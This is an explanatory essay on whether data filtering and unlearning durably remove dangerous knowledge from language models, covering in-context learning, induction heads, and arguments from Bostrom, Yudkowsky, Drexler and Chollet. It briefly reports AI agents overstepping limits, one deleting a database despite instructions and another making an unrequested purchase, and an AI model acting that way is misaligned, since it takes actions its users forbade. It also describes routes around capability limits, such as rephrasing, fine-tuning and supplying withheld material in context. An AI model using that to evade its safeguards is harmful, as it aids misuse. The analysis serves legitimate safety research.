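# General learning ability and the durability of limits on what AI systems can do

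## Language models, their context and the limits placed on them

A capability limit is a deliberate restriction on what an AI system knows or can do, not on what it is allowed to do. Developers usually create one by keeping a subject out of the system's training or by trying to remove it afterwards. They hope that a model ignorant of dangerous virology, for example, can't help anyone misuse that knowledge. Such a limit may not last if the system can learn the subject later from material people give it.

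*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a language model trained on English books, newspapers, patents, scientific journals and case law from before 1931. Apart from a few leaks, this text contains nothing about digital computers or the programming language Python, which appeared in 1991. The researchers gave the model some working Python functions and, without retraining it, had it write new ones. Whatever talkie could do with Python had to come from those examples and from the arithmetic and logic in its training text. The case that matters for safety is a much stronger model whose developer left out something more worrying than Python, and which is then given a full manual on it instead of a handful of examples.

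### Weights and context

Modern language models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training sets these weights. In the first stage, called pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the right token slightly more likely next time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Developers then refine the model in shorter rounds of post-training. After that, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

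A model can also get information from its context, which is everything it has received or written in the current session and can use for its next output. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for the company's Claude models, compares the context to "working memory" and contrasts it with the training data. The context includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, documents and images, the results of any tools the model has used, and the model's own answers and reasoning.

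The context window is the maximum size of all this. Many Claude models have a window of a million tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000 for that model, of which up to 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text, so a million tokens would be about 2,500 pages, enough for a thick textbook and several manuals.

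OpenAI also gives GPT-6 Astra a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026. This leaves the same sort of gap, though nobody intended it as a safety measure. The weights hold no record of what happened in May, so the model can discuss May's news only if that news is in its context.

Here is a minimal example of a model using information that is in its context but not in its weights. A person writes the first two lines, and the model writes the last.

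> A dravvet is a ladder with an odd number of rungs. The ladder in the barn has nine rungs and the one in the shed has eight, so the dravvet is the one in the barn.

There is no such word, so training can't have put anything about dravvets into the weights. The weights do hold a good deal about ladders, counting and odd numbers, and the definition supplies the way to combine them. This is in-context learning: improvement at a task that comes from material in the context, with no change to the weights. Delete the first line and the ability goes with it. (How fixed weights can do this at all is a matter of several competing theories.)

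### Four kinds of limit

Suppose a developer doesn't want a model to write and run Python programs. The model might lack the knowledge because its training never covered Python's commands. It might know every command but lack the skill to combine them into a working program. It might lack access to a machine to run programs on, a manual, or a search engine to find one. Or it might lack permission, meaning that it has the ability and the equipment but is under a rule against using them.

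Knowledge and skill are hard to separate, and many abilities need both, but the two are easier to tell apart from the rest. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes control over a system's capabilities from control over its circumstances. Circumstances include the system's options, meaning what its situation would allow it to do if it tried. His example is a computer without internet access, which rules out certain kinds of hacking however good the hacker is. Circumstances also include the system's incentives, which affect what it would choose among its options.

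*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical definition that fits this division well: a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". It's unclear what trying amounts to in a neural network, but the definition does separate capability from permission. A model that could write the program but declines to still has the capability. Rules can also fail without any change in capability. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recounts how one AI system deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code. In another incident, OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

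The dispute over whether limits last concerns missing knowledge and missing skill. Whether either gap lasts depends on what the model can access. A model that knows no Python and never receives any will not learn it. With a search tool, the same model can look up the manual. Removing the search tool isn't enough to keep the gap open, because a user can still paste the manual in.

### Why and how developers create gaps in knowledge

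One reason to go to this trouble is that training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't always work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The problem is worse for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can remove the refusals by training these models further (fine-tuning), and the developer can't recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which draws on a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, describes careful curation of training data as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". It lists reliable unlearning of dangerous capabilities as another research priority for these models.

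Carlsmith's more general reason for limiting a system's capabilities is that people can more easily anticipate and correct the behaviour of a less capable system. A system that excels at one kind of scientific research but has no talent for hacking or persuasion seems to him much less dangerous than a system with all these skills, and about as useful for curing cancer. Privacy and copyright are also reasons for limits, though they have little to do with catastrophe.

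Data filtering means removing material on a subject from the training data before training a model. A training set can contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to train models without knowledge that could help lead to biological weapons. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 relevant documents to make a blocklist. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pre-training documents, went straight into the training set. The rest could go to a classifier, a small model that scores how likely a text is to contain the unwanted material, and the researchers removed any document that scored above a threshold. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation that training required. For a stricter filter, they skipped the classifier and removed every document with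 two or more blocklist terms, including a fair amount of harmless biology material.

That loss is one reason to filter more finely. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens, so a document with a few objectionable passages can still contribute the rest of its text.

Broader filters are already commonly used. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes automated filtering of sexual content and sensitive personal data from Beam's pre-training corpus, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" for the future. Filters also miss things. Levine and his co-authors ran a classifier over talkie's corpus to catch anachronisms, but the finished model still has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

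Unlearning starts later. It means changing an already trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain material. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state the strict version precisely. Let D be the training data and F, the "forget set", the part whose influence should go. Training involves chance, so training on D yields a probability distribution over possible models rather than one fixed model. Exact unlearning requires that

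distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F) = distribution of Train(D without F).

The altered model must be statistically indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on everything except F. This is rarely achievable for large models, so most researchers settle for an approximate version. It requires the distance between the distributions of the altered and retrained models, by some chosen measure, to be at most a small tolerance τ.

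One option is to retrain the model without the unwanted data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that the field often calls this the "gold standard", but that the price is often prohibitive for today's enormous models. Cheaper methods run into the problem that no one can locate the weights that hold a particular document and delete them like a row in a database.

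A second and seemingly deeper difficulty is that the strict definition needs a list of documents, whereas a safety team usually starts from a topic. It is unclear which documents make up "how to synthesise a toxic molecule", since some of the relevant chemistry is in any school textbook. Yoon and colleagues illustrate the problem with a harmless fact, asking whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Someone has to draw that line by policy, and the mathematics of retraining doesn't help. Data filtering raises the same question, and the blocklist is one answer to it.

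### Absent knowledge and suppressed knowledge

Much of what is called unlearning doesn't meet the strict definition and isn't really meant to. Developers can make certain answers from a model improbable, scramble its internal processing of certain topics, train it to reply that it doesn't know, or put a filter between it and the user. Yoon and colleagues want different words for these methods, such as suppression, obfuscation and refusal. They object that common tests count a model as having forgotten if it fails to answer a fixed list of questions correctly, so a model can easily pass by refusing to answer them all.

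When a language model fails to output some piece of knowledge, its weights may not contain that knowledge, or they may contain it while something keeps it from reaching the output. These two conditions look alike from outside. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a middle condition, in which a method has weakened the knowledge but it can still be partly recovered, and treats true forgetting in large models as an open challenge. Another survey, *SoK* (2025), explains why so many methods only suppress knowledge. Removing it often means modifying all of a model's parameters, which is hard to do at scale and may make the model less useful. Suppression can be applied wherever is convenient, whether to the input, the internal state or the scores from which the model picks its next word.

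Suppressed and absent knowledge differ in what it takes to undo the limit. Suppressed knowledge is still in the model, so it may come out if someone rephrases the question, asks in another language or fine-tunes the model a little. Absent knowledge has to be supplied from outside, through further training or through the context. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) coined the title word for supplying it through the context. That route makes absence the more interesting condition for studying durability. Complete absence is the best that filtering or unlearning could achieve, so better filtering or unlearning can't fix a weakness that remains when the knowledge is completely absent.

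Leaving documents out of the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will lack the knowledge in them, though. Bogen and colleagues observe that a developer could remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman and the model might still produce something that resembles him, because these models generalise beyond the exact examples they were trained on. A capable model may be able to infer some of the missing information from the data that remains.

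### Learning ability and competence

Competence is what a system can currently do at a given task. General learning ability is the ability to acquire new knowledge and skills across many domains from limited material or experience. For example, a translator might speak ten languages but be unable to learn an eleventh, while a linguist speaks only two but can learn a third from a grammar and a month of conversation. If neither knows Swahili, both will score zero on a Swahili exam, but the linguist will score higher after a month with a Swahili grammar and people to talk to.

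Carlsmith defines "general" systems as those capable of "performing (or learning to perform) a very wide variety of tasks", which covers both existing competence and the ability to learn. The difference matters a great deal for capability limits. A developer who filters a subject out of the training data lowers a model's competence in that subject, but may leave its ability to learn the subject almost intact, because that ability depends on reading, reasoning and whatever related knowledge remains after filtering.

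This also complicates the definition of capability as reliable success when a system tries. If a model would succeed at writing Python after an hour with the manual, it is unclear whether the model has that capability, because the definition doesn't specify whether using the manual counts as part of trying. Given the same weights, an evaluator who leaves the context empty will report that the model can't write Python, while one who supplies the manual may report that it can.

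## The argument that a general learner makes its limits temporary

If a model needs only a manual to start writing Python, then whether it stays unable to program depends partly on things outside the model, such as who owns a manual and whether they think of sharing it. The argument that limits on a general learner are temporary starts from this observation. Various authors have made parts of it, and put together it has four premises:

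1. The system can learn in the restricted domain. Some body of material or experience would make it competent there.
2. That material or experience is within reach of the system or of someone using it.
3. The system has enough context, time and computation to learn from it.
4. Something leads the system or its user to do the learning.

If all four hold, the system gains the ability its developer tried to keep out, so the limit lasts only while at least one of them fails.

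The logic is hard to fault, since the premises more or less describe what it takes to learn something. People can dispute whether the premises hold for a given system and subject, and how long one of them might go on failing. Calling a limit temporary doesn't specify how long it will last. It could last for decades if the only account of some industrial process is locked in a safe and the system couldn't work the process out for itself, but a limit on a subject covered in every university library may last only a few hours.

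The premises also affect one another. A better learner needs less material, so material that would be useless to one model may be enough for another. Premise 4 depends heavily on the number of users. If one user in a million would paste in a forbidden manual, a model with ten million users will have about ten such users, while a model with twelve will probably have none. A model may also get around the limit without anyone intending it to. If it has a search tool and an instruction to finish a job, it may look up whatever missing information it needs to finish.

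### What a test with an empty context leaves out

Some notation makes the gap between a test score and a lasting limit easier to see. (It isn't standard, and none of the authors discussed here uses it.) Let

S(t, w, c)

be the probability that a model with weights w succeeds at task t when its context is c. Here c covers whatever the model has beyond the statement of the task, and ∅ means that it has nothing more. A test with an empty context measures S(t, w, ∅). Now let C be the collection of all contexts that the system can reach, whether through its users, its tools or its own earlier writing. The argument concerns the best value over that whole collection:

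B(t, w) = the maximum of S(t, w, c) over all c in C.

B can't be lower than the empty-context score, because using no extra material is always an option, but it can be much higher. For example, a model might solve 4% of a set of programming problems unaided, 55% with a manual, and 70% with the manual and fifty worked exercises. A developer who tests it with an empty context will publish an accurate score of 4%, but the model's limit is B, which is at least 70%.

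The best result found in testing is only a lower bound on B, because testers can try only a few contexts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a window of a million tokens allows 10^5,000,000 different contexts, so a failed search for a good one is rather weak evidence that none exists. To set an upper bound on B, a developer needs some reason to expect every reachable context to fail, such as that the task depends on a fact no reachable text contains.

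Under this definition, B can be near 1 for a model that has learned nothing, because if the context includes the finished program, the model can succeed by copying it. A fairer measure fixes one context and scores it on a family of tasks that whoever assembled the context hasn't seen. The context must stay the same across tasks, since choosing the best one for each task would again allow contexts that contain the answers.

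For misuse, it is useful to compare what the person who supplies the context can do with the model and what she could do alone. She gains little if the model repeats a complete recipe she can already follow, but she may gain a great deal if it can follow a textbook that she can't.

C can also grow without any change to the model's weights, for example when someone publishes a tutorial or connects the model to a search engine. A limit can therefore disappear within months.

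### Direct and indirect reach

One precursor to the argument is Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), about machines that greatly outperform people in almost every intellectual field. Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence: one that thinks like a human but much faster, one made up of a great many lesser minds working together, and one whose thinking is better in quality, as a human's is better than a chimpanzee's. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, these forms differ in "direct reach" because each is suited to different tasks. A huge crowd of ordinary minds might never solve a problem that a single better mind could, but the crowd could eventually build that mind, so its "indirect reach" is the same. Bostrom says present-day humanity has the same indirect reach too, assuming people eventually build some form of superintelligence.

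A test with an empty context measures something close to direct reach. Indirect reach is much wider than B, since it includes doing original research and building new machines. It also has no time limit, which is part of why Bostrom can say that such different systems share it. But time is most of what matters to a developer, because a limit that takes an attacker twenty years of research to overcome has served nearly all of its purpose.

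In the discussion under the reading group's summary, one participant gave a pessimistic estimate of how slow the indirect route can be. Using four lists of important advances, he calculated that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science is organised, saying it can't absorb most of what scientists produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy problems. The analysis was unpublished, so the figure deserves little weight, but on either explanation, having more intelligence available doesn't produce results proportionally sooner.

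Bostrom also considers restricting a system's faculties or its access to information, which he calls "stunting". A system stunted too little may find a way to make itself more intelligent, while one stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software. Giving the system information about only one narrow subject doesn't reassure him either. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a later instalment from the same reading group, a strong AI may infer much from what looks like very little. Bostrom's example is a system whose memory holds only facts about peptide chemistry. From these facts, and from the choice of what to include or leave out, it might infer what instruments the chemists had, how advanced their science was, and something about the society that paid for it.

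He concludes that withholding information shouldn't be the main check on a superintelligence, though some forms of stunting could help during development. The group's summary adds that such methods seem only to "stall" a superintelligence, much as slowing down AI research would. It also raises the possibility that this view is too gloomy, since a restricted system might still be useful enough to help people reach a safer position.

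The argument concerns a hypothetical machine that can learn anything people can learn, and faster. Premise 1 is true of that machine by definition, but it may not be true of an existing language model. Someone who applies Bostrom's conclusion to an existing model therefore has to show that the model can learn the subject in question.

### How little material might be enough

Bostrom's remark about peptides weakens the requirement for relevant material, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) weakens it much further. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker in a binary code, one bit a second, for about a month and a half. The 4,194,304 bits encode a grid of 512 by 256 cells, and further grids arrive at ten-year intervals. From a handful of them, physicists and cryptographers work out that the grids show projections of objects in another universe,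 which has three dimensions of one kind and two of another. They then derive most of its physics. Eventually the humans study the senders' psychology, talk them into providing Internet access, and take over. By then, half a billion years have passed for the humans since the senders first tried to communicate, but only three days for the senders.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his sensory data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity "under direct consideration" by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. This superintelligence would be Bayesian, meaning that it would assign probabilities to hypotheses and revise them as evidence comes in.

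He accepts that there are theoretical limits, and states them. One more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, so n bits can single out at most one of 2^n equally likely hypotheses. The first grid alone has more than four million bits. A repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit carries no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation. He argues that these bounds lie far above what any scientist achieves, and that people who hear "bounded" imagine a bound of a familiar size.

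The clause about correlation causes trouble for the apple. For two theories, Bayes' rule gives

P(relativity | frames) / P(Newton | frames) = [P(relativity) / P(Newton)] × [P(frames | relativity) / P(frames | Newton)].

The last factor compares how well the two theories predict what the camera recorded. At webcam resolution, relativity and Newtonian mechanics predict practically the same fall, so this factor is practically 1 however clever the observer is, and the video barely changes the odds.

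In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist worked through the example and concluded that a superintelligence could not deduce even Newton's law of gravity from the video. Two apples filmed falling together accelerate side by side and don't visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against masses attracting each other. For apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart, the attraction is about 2.7 × 10^-12 newtons, which would move each of them little more than a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (The post gives a smaller distance because of a slip in the acceleration.) A light breeze exerts billions of times more force. To explain the fall by attraction, the machine would have to suppose that an object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple lies out of shot, and a camera on an accelerating spaceship would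 explain the video just as well.

Defenders of Yudkowsky answered that when the evidence fits two theories equally well, one has to choose between them by their simplicity, and that relativity may be about as simple as Newton's law if one counts the symbols in the equations instead of the work of solving them. One of them added that real apples depend on chemistry, which depends on deeper physics, so a machine could favour laws under which apples can exist. The physicist had prepared for this argument by using computer graphics for both pictures in the post, of an apple and of some grass, made with software that includes neither theory of gravity.

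Yudkowsky's literal claim is probably true because it is so modest. A powerful enough mathematician could write down the equations of relativity and keep them on a list. But having the right answer somewhere on a list is far from being able to act on it, and a capability limit fails only when the system can act. Existing machines also provide little evidence for the claim. In a LessWrong discussion titled *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, someone offered a program that had discovered physical laws as evidence. A commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that the program didn't support his claim and was "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". One reason was that the program's makers had told it to look for conservation laws in a situation they had picked because it had some.

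Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, uses a Bayesian model of a reasoning agent to argue that there are important limits on how far an agent can improve its predictions by modifying itself. If an agent's predictions are limited by a lack of data, better reasoning does not supply that data.

When missing knowledge limits what a model can do, the model can derive some of that knowledge but not all of it. A model that has never seen Python could work out that a programming language needs a way to define functions, but not that Python's keyword for this is "def", because the language's designer might as easily have chosen another. A secret code of 40 random bits is the extreme case, because without any evidence about it, even the best possible reasoner has about a 1 in 1.1 trillion chance of guessing it. Dangerous technical subjects involve both kinds of knowledge. Their principles may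 follow from neighbouring sciences, while measured quantities and laboratory tricks mostly have to come from experiments.

The physicist stresses this last point. Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a special balance and a cage to keep out draughts to measure gravity between objects in a laboratory. Thought alone could not have replaced the apparatus. But he had to do the work only once, and any reader can now learn his result from a few thousand tokens of text. So where people have already published the experiments, the learner only has to be able to read and doesn't need to be anything like Yudkowsky's superintelligence.

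*That Alien Message* also assumes an enormous amount of thinking. Yudkowsky's formal ideal is Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis a computer could express, gives more weight to simpler ones and revises the weights as data arrive. It would take infinite computing power. In his story, a whole civilisation spends ten years working on each few million bits. A system that learns from very little data needs correspondingly more time and computation, so relaxing premise 2 makes premise 3 harder to satisfy.

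### Fixed weights and the objection from Drexler

Joseph Carlsmith brings the issue closer to present-day systems. In a short passage on "preventing problematic improvements", *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* explains that a new capability can give a system new ways to gain power, so that new incentives start to affect what it does. If Bob learns how to hack into bank accounts, he becomes more likely to consider plans that involve it. Keeping a system safe may therefore require controlling how much its inputs improve its capabilities. This "seems easier", Carlsmith writes, if the variables that determine how the system responds to inputs, such as a neural network's weights, stay fixed. But people may want systems that learn as they work and remember earlier events, and it could be difficult to predict what those systems will become able to do. He separates this from the broader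 problem of keeping a system safe when its designers retrain or enlarge it, since inputs are only one source of new capabilities.

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) contains the most developed case for fixed systems. He argues that the usual definitions of superintelligence conflate learning with competence. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly and an expert intelligent because he solves hard problems. In humans the two nearly always go together, so the ambiguity does little harm. But a brilliant scientist who could no longer form long-term memories, because of a drug or a brain defect, might still produce brilliant solutions, and nobody would deny his intelligence.

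In AI, Drexler continues, this separation is "simply standard practice". Developers train a system and then release it, and each released version can be a fixed, stable piece of software. In reinforcement learning, for example, rewards shape what the system does during training, but the trained system performs without receiving any. Humans learn from their own experience, one event after another, and pass on knowledge by teaching. AI developers can pool the experience of many copies, train a new version centrally, test it and let everyone download it. Learning from experience is therefore optional in AI. Anyone who assumes that using a competence always involves learning will also assume that an intelligent system must keep changing, and so must be potentially unstable and hard to understand. He thinks this mistake keeps people from seeing many of the available ways to control AI.

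He applies the same thought to general intelligence, which he equates with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. He writes in a heading that "The ability to learn is a capability", and this ability needn't be part of every system people use. Developing a capability means building something that provides it, which can leave the builder unchanged. A translation service could translate superbly without helping to develop new services. On his view, the four premises needn't all hold for any particular product, because a developer can keep the learning in-house and release a product with the resulting skill.

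In-context learning is a counterexample to one step of this argument. The released model is a fixed software object in exactly Drexler's sense, yet it can go from bad at Python to decent within five minutes of use. Fixing the weights, w, fixes the function from a task and a context, c, to a probability of success, but that probability can still change as c changes. In conventional training, the weights store what the system has learned. During use, the growing text of the session does, and it affects the next output just as the weights do.

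The amnesiac scientist already illustrates this. He can't form long-term memories, but he can read a paper after breakfast and apply its method before lunch. By the next morning he will have forgotten it, unless he left himself a note. Colleagues who wanted to keep him ignorant of a technique could rely on his amnesia only until he next read about it. In a 2014 discussion of *Superintelligence 13*, one participant proposed a list of taboo subjects for an AI, including structured programming languages, with a censor to stop it from ever seeing a line of code. Another reader made a similar point in reply, that a system with no access to its own code could still build a stronger intelligence in its data.

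Much of the objection still holds. With fixed weights, a model keeps nothing from a session unless someone or something saves it, so every session starts from the same state, with the same knowledge missing. "Temporary" doesn't quite describe such a limit, because a user can lift it at any time but it returns when the session ends. Saving the manual, or the model's own notes from it, makes the limit much easier to lift the second time. Testers can also rerun the same weights on the same context as often as they like, which they can't do with a person or with a system that changes as it works. And new knowledge has to arrive through the context, as text, images or other data that a developer running the model on its own servers can in principle record and inspect. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that advantage, because anyone can then run the model privately with any context.

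Drexler's claim that learning and competence are separable in principle also holds, but it concerns what developers could build, and the two may be hard to separate in a language model. A model uses the same ability to take in new information and act on it when one user explains how she wants a report laid out and when another pastes in a programming manual. If the ability to learn is a capability, as Drexler says, then an evaluator listing what a released model can do has to include that ability, along with whatever it lets the model learn to do.

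In his picture of separate services, each service may be fixed, but the system as a whole exists to develop new ones on request. Someone with permission can therefore order a missing capability, so how long it stays missing depends on who has that permission.

### Learning ability as a matter of degree

The premise that "the system can learn in the restricted domain" has so far been either true or false, but *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, offers a way to treat it as a quantity. Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". He measures this relative to what the system starts with (its priors), how much experience it gets and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. ARC Prize, an organisation that promotes his approach, explains that the definition leaves out skill itself because developers with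 unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can "buy" as much skill as they like, which hides how well the system copes with anything new. It therefore defines artificial general intelligence as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans.

Data filtering cancels one of these purchases, but leaves open how quickly the model could pick the skill up later.

Suppose two models both score zero on a subject. One reaches 80% after reading 20 pages of material, while the other needs 2,000. The only manual has 300 pages, and the context window holds 500. The fast learner will reach 80% from a fraction of the manual. The slow one can't reach it with this manual, and a manual long enough for it wouldn't fit in the context window. Both models "can learn" the subject given enough material, but the limit is temporary only for the fast one. Premise 1 is therefore of little use until we know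 how fast the system learns, and premises 2 and 3 then have to be checked against that rate.

There is some evidence that skill and efficiency can vary separately in practice. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of abstract puzzles that are meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation or brute force. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these benchmarks, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. This comparison is between performance and cost, so it is only a rough guide to how much material a system needs, which is what matters for a capability limit.

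The puzzles are also a narrow sample of what there is to learn, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that an approach built so closely around them risks measuring aptitude at those puzzles instead of general intelligence. It also points out that Chollet's definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals. A system could therefore be an extremely efficient learner and never learn anything unless asked, in which case whether premise 4 held would depend entirely on its users.

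The word "scope" in the definition is where the claim that a system is a *general* learner gets weaker. Every learner has a scope, and none learns everything equally well. People pick up faces and spoken languages with little effort and are terrible at memorising strings of random digits. A language model might learn a notation from two pages of explanation and get nowhere with a skill that takes weeks of trial and error. If "general" means able to learn in every domain, then premise 1 follows from the word, but no known system fits the description. If it means able to learn in a great many domains, as it does in ordinary use, then the restricted domain might be one of the exceptions. (Carlsmith's suggestion of building specialised systems amounts to making exceptions on purpose.)

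A model's success in many other domains makes success in a restricted one more likely. How much more likely is unclear, because the developer chose what to remove from the training data deliberately, not at random, and a broad filter also removes some related material. A model that has never read about viruses may also have read less about cells and proteins, knowledge that would have helped it understand a virology textbook. It may therefore learn most slowly in the subject that worries its developer, even if it learns everything else easily.

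## How a model with fixed weights learns from its input

When a user pastes a programming manual into a model's context, the weights do not change, so the manual can affect the answer only by changing the numbers that the weights act on. (Some systems do change their weights during use, but that is a different kind of learning.) Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks in which a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens into the processing of later ones.

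### Attention

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may be thousands long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. Part of each layer processes each token's vector separately, and the rest consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens. Pythia 6.9B, a fairly small open model that researchers often study, has 32 layers with 32 heads in each.

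At each token, a head does the following:

1. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix of weights to get a query, q, which encodes the kind of information to fetch.
2. It multiplies the vector of every token so far by a second matrix to get a key, k, and by a third to get a value, v. The key is for matching, and the value is the information to pass on.
3. For each token i, it computes the dot product q · k_i, which is large when the query and the key match.
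4. It converts these scores into shares that add up to 1: a_i = exp(q · k_i) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j).
5. It mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result, after one more multiplication by fixed weights, to the current token's vector.

If three tokens score 4, 1 and 0, their shares are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so nearly all the information comes from the best match. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

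Training fixes all the matrices, but the attention shares depend on the text. If the text defines the invented word "dravvet" as a ladder with an odd number of rungs, heads can copy "ladder" and "odd" from the definition into the vector of a later "dravvet". Without the definition, the same heads with the same weights have no definition to copy from.

### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the context. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, gives the example of the sequence A B C A B, where the next token should be C.

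Two attention heads in different layers let a model that has seen B followed by C predict C when B appears again. In the earlier layer, a "previous-token head" copies into each token's vector the identity of the token before it, so the vector at C records both C and the B before it. In the later layer, the induction head at the final B forms a query that matches any token with B before it, which here is only C. The head attends to C and copies it, which raises the probability that the model outputs C.

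The procedure is the same whatever A, B and C are. Even if they were three made-up words that never appeared in the training data, the model could still repeat them in the right order.

Olsson and her co-authors followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, the advantage was below 0.15 nats, a logarithmic unit of prediction error. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it jumped to about 0.4, meaning the model gave the correct 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gave the correct 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. Standard single-layer models can't form induction heads, and they showed no such jump. When the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough to form them, the jump appeared. In small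 attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

The new behaviour also makes some predictions worse. After the jump, models were worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

Some induction heads in a model with 13 billion parameters (weights) also matched text that was similar but not identical. One aligned sentences in English, French and German, attending to the word that should come next in meaning despite differences in word order. Another worked on lines like "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. These are a few hand-picked heads, and Olsson and colleagues describe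 their evidence for large models as mainly correlational.

Later work found that induction heads matter less than earlier research had suggested. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with function-vector heads, which produce a compact numerical summary of a task. Adding that summary to a model's computation can make the model perform the task with no examples in the context. They disabled each kind of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, giving the models ten examples of each task. In models above a billion parameters, disabling function-vector heads did a lot of damage, while disabling induction heads but sparing the best function-vector heads did about as little damage as disabling heads at random.

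They attribute most of the disagreement to differences in what was measured. Predicting the 500th token of ordinary text better than the 50th is a rather different ability from doing a task after ten examples. The two kinds of attention head are also related, since many function-vector heads start as induction heads and change during training.

The 2022 result has held up better on tasks that involve continuing a repeating sequence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that without induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance, so it had another way to do part of the task.

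### One small problem and three theories

We can know which heads matter without knowing what procedure they carry out together. Three theories of that procedure are easiest to compare on a small problem. Suppose the context contains the examples 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, and the model has to give the output for 4. A person would probably say 12.

**Inference over known tasks.** Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that the model works out which of the tasks implicit in its training data the examples come from. They call each such task a concept:

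p(output | prompt) = Σ over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt).

They write an integral to allow for a continuous range of concepts. Their example is a prompt with the statements that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gave "Polish" the highest probability. Biographies in its training data often give a name and then a nationality, so the model only had to identify that pattern.

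Suppose the model initially gives this pattern a probability of 1%, and each example is ten times as likely under it as under the alternatives. The probability rises to 9% after one example, 50% after two and 91% after three. If the probability starts at zero, it stays at zero however many examples follow. Xie and his co-authors prove that prediction becomes optimal as examples accumulate, but they assume that the concept that generates the prompt belongs to the family of concepts that generated the training data.

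Suppose a model was trained only on "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 2", with random noise of variance 1 in the outputs. Given the examples 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, doubling is about 1,800 times as likely as leaving the number unchanged, so the model predicts 8 for an input of 4. More examples of tripling will only increase the probability it assigns to doubling.

**Fitting a new function.** Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, tested whether a transformer can do better than choose from a list. They say that a model M can learn a class of functions in context, up to an error ε, if

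E[ loss(M(P), f(x_query)) ] ≤ ε,

where P is a prompt of example pairs from a randomly drawn function f, followed by a new input. They trained a small transformer, with 9.5 million parameters, only on number sequences of this kind. Each function multiplied 20 input numbers by 20 hidden coefficients and added up the results.

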